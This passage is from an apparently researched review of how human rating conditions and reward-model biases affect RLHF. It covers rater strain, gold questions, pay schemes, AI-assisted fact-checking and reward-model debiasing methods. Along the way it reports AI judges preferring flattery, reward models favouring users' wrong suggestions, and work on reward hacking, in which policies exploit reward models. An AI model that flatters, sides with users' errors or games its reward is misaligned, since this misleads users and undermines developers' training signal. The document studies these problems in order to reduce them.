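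Time pressure is one of several ways such conditions could affect ratings. A rater who has five minutes to compare two 500-word answers would need more than four to read them at an ordinary pace, leaving less than a minute to check facts.

A rater comparing answers outside their expertise, such as two explanations of a chemical reaction, can guess, which adds random error, or pick the one that sounds more expert, which adds systematic error if other raters do the same. Picking the expert-sounding answer may feel more conscientious, but it does more damage to the reward model.

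A hurried rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. The effect would depend on the chatbot's preferences, which can differ from people's. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, for example, chose flattery much more often than people did. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also tend to agree with each other, so their ratings may look unusually reliable. A developer would then pay for human ratings and unknowingly get an AI judge's biases. Some developers use AI judges openly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3, a family of language models.

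### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could also change what raters like. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay practical advice. If many raters work under similar conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, and there is no direct evidence for it.

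If a share f of the ratings comes from raters in this state, and the state changes their probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall probability becomes

P = P₀ + f · δ

where P₀ is the probability without the shift. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the validating answer gains a score lead of 0.12. Under the optimisation pressure used in the rice example (β = 10), that lead would multiply its odds by about 3.3. The values of f and δ are illustrations, since nobody has measured either.

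As with other systematic errors, more raters would not remove the shift. If people in the same workplace also tend to err together, a large workforce provides less independent information than its size suggests. The paper uses a standard formula for clustered surveys:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

N is the number of raters, n is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters is about 48. The correlation makes the average harder to estimate, but it does not create or enlarge the shift. The size of the correlation among RLHF raters is also unknown.

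The argument is weakest on the direction of the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw on psychological research in which people use their current feelings to judge things and seek comfort when distressed. But a rater who has read accounts of abuse all day might become numb, or impatient with long expressions of sympathy. A rater who is merely tired might click at random.

Companies could test this hypothesis with records they may already have. If it is right, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow as they see more distressing material. The change might appear within a session as such prompts accumulate, or after a period of safety labelling. If preferences stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, instructions and chatbot version, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

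Outsiders can only test finished models for the predicted result. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and collects at least five answers to each from every model. Software would measure how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it contains relative to practical advice. The paper assumes that ordinary training for friendliness should make a model warmer on every topic, while strained raters should make it more validating mainly on distressing ones. But a company could produce the second pattern deliberately, because most people would want a chatbot to treat grief differently from a factual question.

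The planned pilot would compare three stages in the training of one Tülu 3 model. It can test whether the measurements are reliable and whether preference training made the model more validating. Because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model, the pilot cannot test whether strain changed human raters' choices. Testing the effect of strain would require companies' records of individual raters, or an experiment that randomly assigns people to different working conditions and has them all compare the same answers.

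## Trials of better ways to collect ratings

Companies that buy ratings choose the instructions, the raters, the time allowed, the buttons on the screen and the pay. Most trials of these choices measure how accurate or consistent the ratings become. Few also train a reward model on those ratings, so the effect of better ratings on a chatbot is often unclear.

### Instructions and separate criteria

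*WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote answers with references. It is an early example of giving raters detailed instructions, in this case a video and a long document. For each comparison, raters read the first answer, judged how trustworthy its references were, and marked every claim for relevance and support. They did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several qualities, and then said which was more useful overall. The instructions gave most weight to unsupported information, and next to whether the answer addressed the core question.

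A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the 21,548 that the project collected took about 3,600 hours. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step on only a tenth of the comparisons and could give just the final rating on the rest.

The researchers did not require raters to check facts independently, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. If one person chose a tie and the other chose a side, that counted as half an agreement. InstructGPT's raters agreed about as often, although the two projects used different questions.

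The researchers trained the reward model only on the final rating. When they tried also training it to predict some of the other ratings, its accuracy on held-out comparisons did not improve significantly. The extra steps may still have led raters to choose their final ratings more carefully, but testing this would require a second group of raters with shorter instructions.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for practising lawyers to judge answers to legal tasks. The researchers used 30 tasks, such as drafting arguments against a summary judgment brief, and varied the prompt to have Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality. With a rubric, the lawyers scored one answer against a list of criteria written for that task, which added points for required elements and subtracted points for faults such as invented facts. In a comparison, they picked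 the better of two answers overall.

Comparisons recovered the intended order much better than rubric scores did. Their average rank correlation with it was 0.908, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The difference was smaller for single judgements. Comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, where 50% is chance. With about 51 comparisons per task, a modest advantage in each was enough to put the answers in nearly the right order.

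Comparisons were also quicker than rubric scores, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, though much of it was unpaid. At the $1,000 an hour they assumed for lawyers from partner firms, the median comparison would cost $32 and the median rubric score $79.

But about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. The lawyers may have favoured length itself, or recognised better work that happened to be longer. The trial also changed two things at once, since raters using the rubric judged separate criteria and saw only one answer. It therefore doesn't rule out Coyne's proposal to ask about each quality separately, which raters could do with both answers in view.

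### Recruitment, training and practice

WebGPT's researchers hired 56 people through two companies, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree. Applicants first did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. The five most active raters supplied about half of the data, so the habits of any one of them could have noticeably affected the reward model.

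Screening of this kind selects people who can follow the instructions and who judge as the researchers do, so it protects less well against a preference that the researchers share. All the raters in the legal trial were experts, so the trial does not show how much expertise helps. Wu and Aji's comparison of educated raters with crowd workers is better evidence on that question.

Hiring more raters per item helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If each rater had an independent 75% chance of being right on every sentence, a majority of five would be right about 90%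 of the time. The smaller gain suggests that raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

Practice made these raters more accurate, so a one-session trial may underestimate how accurate a regular workforce can be and overestimate how much help it needs.

### Time, sources and the Skywork trial

Checking facts is slow. Jain and colleagues' raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that rate, checking two answers of ten sentences each would take 48 minutes, nearly five times as long as a comparison took in the WebGPT project. Developers who want facts checked therefore have to pay for much more of raters' time, check only some claims, or give raters better tools.

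In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much information and tools improve a reward model. They started with a model that was trained on filtered comparisons and averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. They then added comparisons that people had checked under one of three conditions.

In the simplest condition, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. In another, they also saw task information that a language model had written for each pair: the kind of task, how objective and how controversial it was, the qualities the user probably wanted, and advice on how to judge it. Under the full protocol, raters also had search engines and AI assistants. They had to search the web when a task involved checking facts and have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. They could consult AI systems on other tasks, but had to make the decision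 themselves.

| Ratings added | Reward model's average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With task information | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people worked under all three conditions, but each condition used a different set of comparisons so that they could not rely on memory. Before the trial, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on each set and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points from unaided rating is therefore too small to distinguish from a difference between the sets. The further 0.7 points from task information are only just larger than that spread. The full protocol's gain is much less likely to be due to such a difference.

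The trial doesn't show which tool was responsible for the gain. Looking things up also takes time, so some of the gain may come from raters spending longer on each pair. The AI assistants may have supplied some of the judgement too, but in a related test, the reward model gained only about 0.1 points when language models filtered the new comparisons without human help, while filtering by people raised it 2.3 points above the starting model.

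Several of the benchmarks reward factual or technical correctness, which a search or a test run can verify. Such tools would probably help less with judging tone. More accurate reward models do not always produce better chatbots, so a 3.2-point benchmark gain may not fully carry over to a chatbot trained against the model.

### Ties, uncertainty and reasons

If the screen has no button for a tie, a rater who finds two answers equally good has to guess, which adds random error to the ratings. WebGPT's raters could choose "Equally good" on a five-point scale.

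A rater might mark a tie because two soup recipes are equally good, or because they can't judge which of two doses of medicine is right. A separate "cannot tell" button would distinguish these cases. Suppose a rater knows the right answer on 70 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 30, getting 15 wrong. By the earlier bound for random flips, those 100 ratings are worth about as much as 49 correct ones. If the rater skipped the 30 pairs instead, the developer would have 70 correct ratings and a list of 30 questions for a specialist. Without the specialist, the reward model would learn nothing about the skipped pairs, which might all be about medicine.

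Raters may use an opt-out button to avoid work. WebGPT's researchers removed a button for marking questions as unsuitable because they felt that raters used it too often. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess" but asked raters to try to avoid it, and counted it as a wrong answer. Counting it as wrong makes sense when the goal is a verdict on every sentence, but it gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as a confident mistake. Neither project compared raters who had the button with raters who did not.

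Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer has so far shown little benefit in training. WebGPT's researchers merged "much better" with "better", and Meta dropped its loss term for strong preferences after Llama 2. In principle, these ratings could show how much the Pell Grant information matters to the few students who need it. But raters use scales differently, so one may choose "much better" where another would choose "better".

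There is little direct evidence on whether writing a reason for a choice makes a rater more accurate. A hurried rater can choose first and justify the choice afterwards. Reasons can still help developers find systematic errors. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, for example, a rater's explanation revealed that made-up statistics had persuaded the rater.

### Checking raters against experts or themselves

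Developers also need to know which raters are working carefully, which is difficult to tell when careful people can disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to find out, using a model in which a rater reads a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses.

An expert can rate some of the same pairs. If p is the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A and q is the probability that the expert does, then

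P(rater agrees with expert) = (1 + c · η)/2, where c is the average of 4 · (p − ½) · (q − ½)

Suppose that careful raters and the expert both split 80 to 20 on every pair, so c is 0.36. A rater who always reads carefully agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 64.4% of the time. Telling these two raters apart, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 1,900 pairs.

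The alternative is to show some pairs to the same rater twice. The rater then gives the same answer with probability

P(same answer twice) = (1 + (1 − δ) · η)/2

where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, the careful rater repeats 95% of the choices and the occasional guesser repeats 86%. About 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that, even with the best possible statistical test, experts would have to inspect between 100 and 500 comparisons per rater for three of the four real preference datasets they studied. If each rater completes 1,000 comparisons a week, checking everyone weekly would require experts to inspect 10% to 50% of all comparisons, so much work that a company could reasonably hire them to do the rating instead. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

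Repeated pairs cost less, but they detect only guessing, so they would miss a rater who always chooses the longer answer. The method also needs a realistic value for δ, which the repeat ratings described earlier do not provide.

### Gold questions

A gold question has a trusted answer, so a developer can check a rater without hiring an expert each time. Suppose a company mixes ten of them into a rater's work and allows at most one error. If a rater is right with probability a on each question, the chance of passing is

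P(pass) = a¹⁰ + 10 · a⁹ · (1 − a)

A rater who guesses on half the questions and gets the other half right is 75% accurate and passes about 24% of the time, while a rater who is 98% accurate passes about 98% of the time. If a fifth of the workforce guessed this often, removing everyone who failed would reduce their share to about 6%. With 20 gold questions and two permitted errors, the guesser would pass 9% of the time and the accurate rater 99%.

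In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the previous one, argue that gold questions should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. If careful people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the rater made an effort. If raters can easily recognise a gold question, they can take care over it and rush the others.

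The developer finds candidate pairs with an existing reward model, which estimates the probability P that one answer wins. The certainty of a pair is 2 · |P − ½|. The developer takes the most certain pairs, and human experts can then remove unsuitable ones. On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model's choice matched the recorded choice for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

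The human review is essential because this shortcut could carry over the reward model's biases. If the model gives polish a lot of weight, some of its highest-confidence choices may be polished wrong answers, and a rater who checked the facts would fail those questions.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person chose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were checks. Half the participants got real gold questions as checks, and the other half got the same two questions with an added instruction to choose a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right.

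| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

These figures cover the other seven questions. Real gold questions separated the groups better, but only by 4.1 points, or less than a third of a question per person. With 45 people in each half, that difference could easily be chance. The added instruction was also random, so it sometimes asked people to pick the more harmful answer. Someone who judged the answers carefully but overlooked the instruction would then have failed.

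Gold questions with obvious answers measure whether raters are paying attention, not whether they check facts. In earlier experiments, raters passed attention checks and still missed most factual errors. Raters can also pass gold questions without checking facts when the correct answer also looks better. Suppose the correct answer is the more polished one in 90% of pairs, as in the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons. A rater who always chose the more polished answer would get 90% of randomly drawn gold questions right and would pass the ten-question test 74% of the time.

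To measure fact-checking, the company needs some gold questions that pair a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one whose error takes a search to find. Even conscientious raters will miss some of these errors. If they are 85% accurate, only 54% would pass a test that allows one mistake, so the company would have to allow more mistakes or use more questions. It would also need to pay someone to establish the correct answers.

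### Bonuses and hourly pay

Liu, Wang and colleagues also study how to base raters' pay on such checks. Their model is a game between a company and a rater. The company offers a contract, and the rater then decides how much care to take, which the company can't see directly. In a bonus contract, the rater gets a fixed wage plus a bonus for passing at least k of n checks.

More checks help less than they would if raters ignored the contract, because raters can respond to a more precise test by doing just enough to clear the threshold. The company therefore has to set the threshold close to the quality it wants. With n checks, the company's loss, compared with being able to see the rater's effort, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n · log n), so going from 100 to 400 checks cuts it by a little more than half. If pay instead rises steadily with the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks in proportion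 to 1/n, and the same increase cuts it by three quarters. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that this second scheme gives the company less control over the exact level of effort.

If guessing saves time, a small bonus may not be enough to discourage it. On the ten-question test, with a base payment of 1 and a bonus of 0.5, a careful rater earns about 1.49 per batch and one who guesses on half the questions earns 1.12. But if guessing takes no time, the second rater can finish two batches while the careful rater finishes one, earning 2.24. When raters can take as many batches as they like, the bonus has to be about twice the base payment before careful work pays better. WebGPT avoided much of this problem by paying raters by the hour instead of by the comparison.

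There is limited evidence from working raters on whether performance-based pay improves ratings. Everyone in the Prolific experiment could earn the same bonus, so the experiment shows which check identified careless people but not whether the bonus made anyone more careful. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), performance-based pay did not make people more accurate at checking AI-suggested labels for tables of emissions data. Pay can encourage effort, but it doesn't help raters who lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Bonuses for matching the majority could make ratings worse if most raters prefer polished answers.

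### Help from AI

AI systems can check answers for raters or point out possible flaws. In 2024 OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict with its reasoning. It repeats this 50 times and takes the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of usable attempts that agree with that verdict. On 1,918 sentences with trusted labels, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

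The AI did much worse when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3%. Using the human majority for these sentences and the AI for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, and people had to check only 15% of the sentences. The researchers picked the 0.62 cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. But a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

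Jain and colleagues then tested ten ways of helping people rate the 280 difficult sentences. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. They did better when they saw only search results and selected quotations, which helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that the assisted raters were right on about 85% of the difficult sentences.

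Under this arrangement, no person would see the AI's confident mistakes, so they would go uncorrected. Based on the published percentages, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and its confidence was above the cut-off on about 125 of them. These confident mistakes made up about three quarters of the roughly 167 errors that remained after the best form of help. Because they all came from one system, they could share a pattern that a reward model would learn. Accuracy also counts missed errors and false alarms equally, although they may affect training differently. Missed errors reward false claims, while false alarms penalise correct ones and may teach a chatbot to hedge or leave them out.

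Help also became less useful as raters gained experience. After practice, even search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and help that suggested a verdict reduced it. A company that tests an assistant on new raters and then keeps using it could therefore make its experienced raters less accurate.

Over-reliance also varied from person to person in *Bias in the Loop*, where people with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how people treated its later suggestions, so a few early mistakes may not be enough to make raters cautious. Requiring corrections raised overall accuracy only from 66% to 68%. Jain and colleagues cite other research that suggests asking people for their own decision before showing them the AI's advice.

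AI ratings can also help decide how many people should rate each comparison. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares ratings of written and spoken answers, reports that people agreed more with each other when the AI ratings of two answers were clearly different. It suggests assigning fewer raters to those pairs and more to pairs with similar AI ratings. This could save money where the gap in AI ratings reflects a real difference in quality. But people and AI systems may also agree because both prefer the more polished answer, and the plan would then assign the fewest raters to the comparisons that most need a fact-check.

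## Trials of repairing the data and the reward model

Developers often have to work with ratings already collected or a reward model that another company trained. They can give suspect ratings less weight during training, remove the effect of style from the reward model's scores, or train on more information than the raters' verdicts. Each repair depends on an assumption about the errors. Researchers often test the repair on errors they created themselves, which may fit the assumption better than real errors do.

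### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose that a share e of the ratings record the opposite of what a careful rater would choose, and that these flips fall at random. If careful raters prefer answer A with probability P, the expected share of votes for A is

P(observed) = (1 − 2e)P + e

This is the earlier formula for random errors, rearranged. A developer who knows e can build this formula into training. The reward model still turns a score gap into P, but the loss compares the votes with P(observed) instead of P.

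In the rice example, random clicks on 40% of ratings give e = 0.2, and the plain answer wins 68% of the votes. The corrected fit gives P = (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8, so the score gap rises from 0.75 back to 1.39. A bad click also distorts the corrected fit less, because the loss on a single vote can't exceed −ln e, or 1.61, however confidently the reward model predicts the opposite.

If the careless 40% always choose the polished answer, the plain one wins only 48% of the votes. With the same e, the developer would infer P = (0.48 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.47, and the polished answer's lead in log-odds would grow from 0.08 to 0.13. The correction divides the distance from one half by 1 − 2e, so it can widen a lead but never reverse one. The formula P(observed) = (1 − s)P, where s is the share of automatic votes for polish, fits this case and recovers P = 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. But the votes fit s = 0 and P =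 0.48 just as well, so the developer would need gold questions with polished wrong answers to estimate s.

A wrong estimate of e also distorts the score gap. If the developer assumed e = 0.3 in the case of random clicks, the inferred P would be 0.95 and the gap 2.94, twice its true size. The formula implies that no answer can win more than 1 − e of the votes. So if a developer took Cleanlab's estimate of 39% noise in HH-RLHF as a flip rate, training would push the score gap up without limit wherever raters split more unevenly than 61 to 39.

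### Modelling each rater's reliability

A single flip rate ignores differences between raters. The earlier model, in which a rater either reads a pair carefully or guesses, can give each rater k a separate rate of careful reading, a_k:

P(rater k chooses A) = a_k · P + (1 − a_k)/2

Suppose half of 1,000 ratings come from raters who always read carefully and half from raters who always guess. Pooled together, the ratings have a flip rate of 25%, and by the earlier bound they are worth about 1,000 × 0.5² = 250 careful ratings. A developer who knew which raters were guessing would have 500 careful ratings. The developer could also let the rate a_k vary with the length of the answers or the hours a rater has worked, if the company keeps such records.

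The estimate of a_k has to come from repeated pairs or gold questions, since judging raters by how often they agree with the majority can make careful raters look unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues consider it an open question whether giving some ratings less weight improves a reward model.

### Dropping ratings that clash with similar ones

Pan and colleagues look for ratings that clash with those of similar answers, without asking who gave them. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. Here the ratings are the supply and the reward model's predictions are the demand. Matching rating i with prediction j costs

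cost = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

where z represents a prompt and its answer as a list of numbers, r_i is the rating, r̂_j is the prediction and ℓ measures how far apart they are. A match is cheap when the two texts are similar and the rating fits the prediction.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every rating, but SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of them. It can therefore leave out the ratings that match worst, and it trains the reward model on the rest. If twenty similar recipes have high ratings and one has a low rating, SelectiveRM is likely to leave out the low rating. The best κ was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels, and a developer would have to estimate that share.

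Pan and colleagues tested the method on ratings of single answers from three datasets. They converted the ratings to high or low, flipped some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. The table shows how much of the variation in the test labels each reward model explained (r²). F-correction is an older method that corrects the loss for estimated flip rates, and ILDE is the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

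| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.7% | 39.5% | 64.2% |
| F-correction | 11.6% | 40.9% | 66.8% |
| ILDE | 27.5% | 45.6% | 75.2% |
| SelectiveRM | 30.8% | 46.1% | 77.2% |

Correcting for flip rates helped only a little. Methods like ILDE, which allow some examples to be more error-prone than others, already achieved most of SelectiveRM's gain. Policies trained against SelectiveRM's scores also did somewhat better on safety tests. For a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another, but these scores do not measure whether the answers stayed helpful.

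The flipped labels stood in for human error, and SelectiveRM depends on errors being inconsistent with the ratings of similar answers. If most raters reward polish, a high rating for a polished wrong answer will be consistent with those ratings, and the method may drop the careful rater's low one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors imitate a systematic pattern. They also treated the original labels as correct because Cleanlab flagged few of them, but UltraFeedback's labels reflect GPT-4's bias toward bold text and lists.

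### Building the reward from a few factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, keep all the ratings but restrict what the reward model can learn from them. Their reward is a sum of factors,

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

where θ measures how strongly an answer shows each factor and Φ is how much that factor is worth in every answer. Neither may be negative, so an answer cannot lose points for a fault except by showing less of something good. Both are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, which lets the reward model represent uncertainty where ratings conflict. The training objective penalises departures from a starting assumption that most factors are close to zero. A factor therefore keeps its weight only if it helps to explain enough of the ratings.

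Accidental patterns should then drop out of the reward. This is plausible for a quirk in a few hundred comparisons, but raters' shared taste for polish helps explain many ratings, so a method that selects a few useful factors may keep it. Duan and colleagues report that their reward model is harder for the policy to exploit than strong baselines and performs better on unfamiliar data.

### What five reward models still favoured in 2026

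Developers can also leave the ratings alone and try to remove the influence of style from the finished reward model, as Arena's style control does for chatbot rankings. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) first examined which biases remained in five public reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and each is built on a different language model. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older, smaller model that OpenAssistant built on the language model DeBERTa.

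The researchers measured length bias with school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer of about 184 words first with a correct answer of about 171 words, then with a wordier version of the same correct answer, at about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The DeBERTa model picked it more often when it was wordier. Several of the newer models picked it less often, so wordiness could make them prefer a wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

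All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When only the correct answer was introduced this way, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The position of an answer in a list of options also affected its score in every model.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right without help, then added a suggestion from the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it between 24% of the time (the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen) and 63% of the time (DeBERTa). The Allen Institute model favored the wrong answer 58% of the time, although it was almost perfect when the user's suggestion was correct.

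Fein and colleagues also found that scores depended on which language model's writing an answer resembled. They measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They interpret this as a bias toward or against particular models' styles. Some of the bias may be legitimate, since answers typical of a better language model may be better.

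### Removing one direction from the score

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers h, its hidden state, and its last layer computes the score from them. To find a direction for length, Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. They then removed that direction, p, from every answer:

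h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Here α sets the strength, and α = 1 removes the direction completely. The method needs no retraining, but it assumes that the bias lies mostly along one direction and that this direction encodes little else.

A small example shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose h has two numbers, correctness and length, and the score is twice the correctness plus the length. A short correct answer (1, 0) scores 2 and a long wrong one (0, 3) scores 3. If p is exactly the length direction (0, 1), removing it changes the scores to 2 and 0. But if correct answers in the data also tended to be longer, p might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction also reduces the reward for correctness, so the short correct answer scores only 0.8 instead of 2.

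The method reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and reduced the effect of position in three of the five models. After the uncertainty correction, the reward models still preferred direct answers on questions they got right but preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong. A related correction dealt with statements of low, medium or high confidence. At full strength, it raised the correlation between a Skywork model's preferred confidence and the correctness of its choice from 0.18 to 0.39. In the Allen Institute model, full strength lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10 while half strength raised it to 0.33, so the strength has to be tuned for each reward model.

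For sycophancy, the researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty avoids this trade-off only where someone can tell that the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues also think the preference for particular models' styles is too closely tied to content for a simple correction of this kind.

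Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length, position or combined corrections and did not change with the uncertainty correction. Fein and colleagues report that the loss was statistically within a margin of five percentage points. That margin is as wide as the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so a loss within it could still matter to developers.

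They also tested the length correction with best-of-64. On new mathematics problems, it almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general prompts, it improved a length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models. The researchers calculated a new direction there from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, which suggests that a correction may not transfer well between different kinds of task. They did not train a policy with the corrected scores.

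### Changing neurons with CIRM

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, a method that changes the activity of fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons, mostly in the early layers. CIRM finds the neurons whose activity rises or falls most closely with an answer's length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks or bold text. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM sets each of these neurons to its median value, so that they no longer distinguish one answer from another.

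The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench for FsfairX, one of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues found strongly preferred bold text. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character.

| FsfairX version | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

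CIRM avoided the crude penalty's loss on pairs where the longer answer was better, but it also changed very little. The penalty gained seven points where the shorter answer was better and three points overall. CIRM was also tested on the part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style. There it lowered FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 49.0% and raised the accuracy of a smaller reward model, GRM, from 45.7% to 47.6%.

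Shinoda and colleagues then used the reward models to select training pairs for DPO. When they used FsfairX, CIRM raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.8% to 39.5%, and its raw win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%. The length penalty raised the adjusted rate more, to 44.0%, but lowered the raw rate to 46.9%. Such a penalty may hurt users who value detail, among others. CIRM also slightly lowered the raw win rate, and the score on a second test of chat quality, for a Gemma model trained on pairs selected with GRM.

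### Choosing edits with BiasReducer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the weights w of the last layer. For each of seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, they find a direction C in which hidden states vary with the feature, and adjust the weights:

w_new = w − λ · [(w · C)/(C · C)] · C

This has the same effect on a score as removing C from the hidden state with strength λ, as Fein and colleagues do. BiasReducer differs in how it finds the directions and in choosing which ones to remove for each new dataset. For each feature, it sets λ to the value that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons within a fixed limit. It then uses the new dataset's answers and scores, but not the votes, to pick the features that seem to influence the scores most.

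The researchers tested it on five reward models and three sets of pairs. They built one set, Arena-StyleConflict, from public Arena votes on single-turn English conversations without code. They kept pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the user had preferred the shorter one. They then sampled 1,000 of these pairs. The table compares average accuracy with that of RRM, which trains the reward model further on additional pairs made from existing data.

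| Test | Original | RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, plainer answer is better | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The gain of 18 points on the Arena pairs should be judged against the 50% that a coin toss would score and the 100% that a rule of always choosing the shorter answer would score. The set leaves out every pair in which users preferred the longer answer. Suppose that users prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and that an edit lowers accuracy on those from 85% to 70% while raising it on the rest from 33% to 51%. Overall accuracy would fall from about 64% to 62%. These figures are invented, but they show how a correction can do well on Arena-StyleConflict and still remove detail that many users wanted.

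Training experiments provide some evidence that editing the reward model does not lower the general quality of answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues took the reward model that had gained most on the Arena pairs, trained two small policies with its original and edited versions, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. For Qwen3-4B, training with the original rewards raised average length from 274 to 331 words, while training with the edited rewards raised it to only 285. Quality out of 10 was 4.29 with the original rewards and 4.53 with the edited ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was almost the same with both (4.02 and 4.01), and answers were shorter with the edited rewards.

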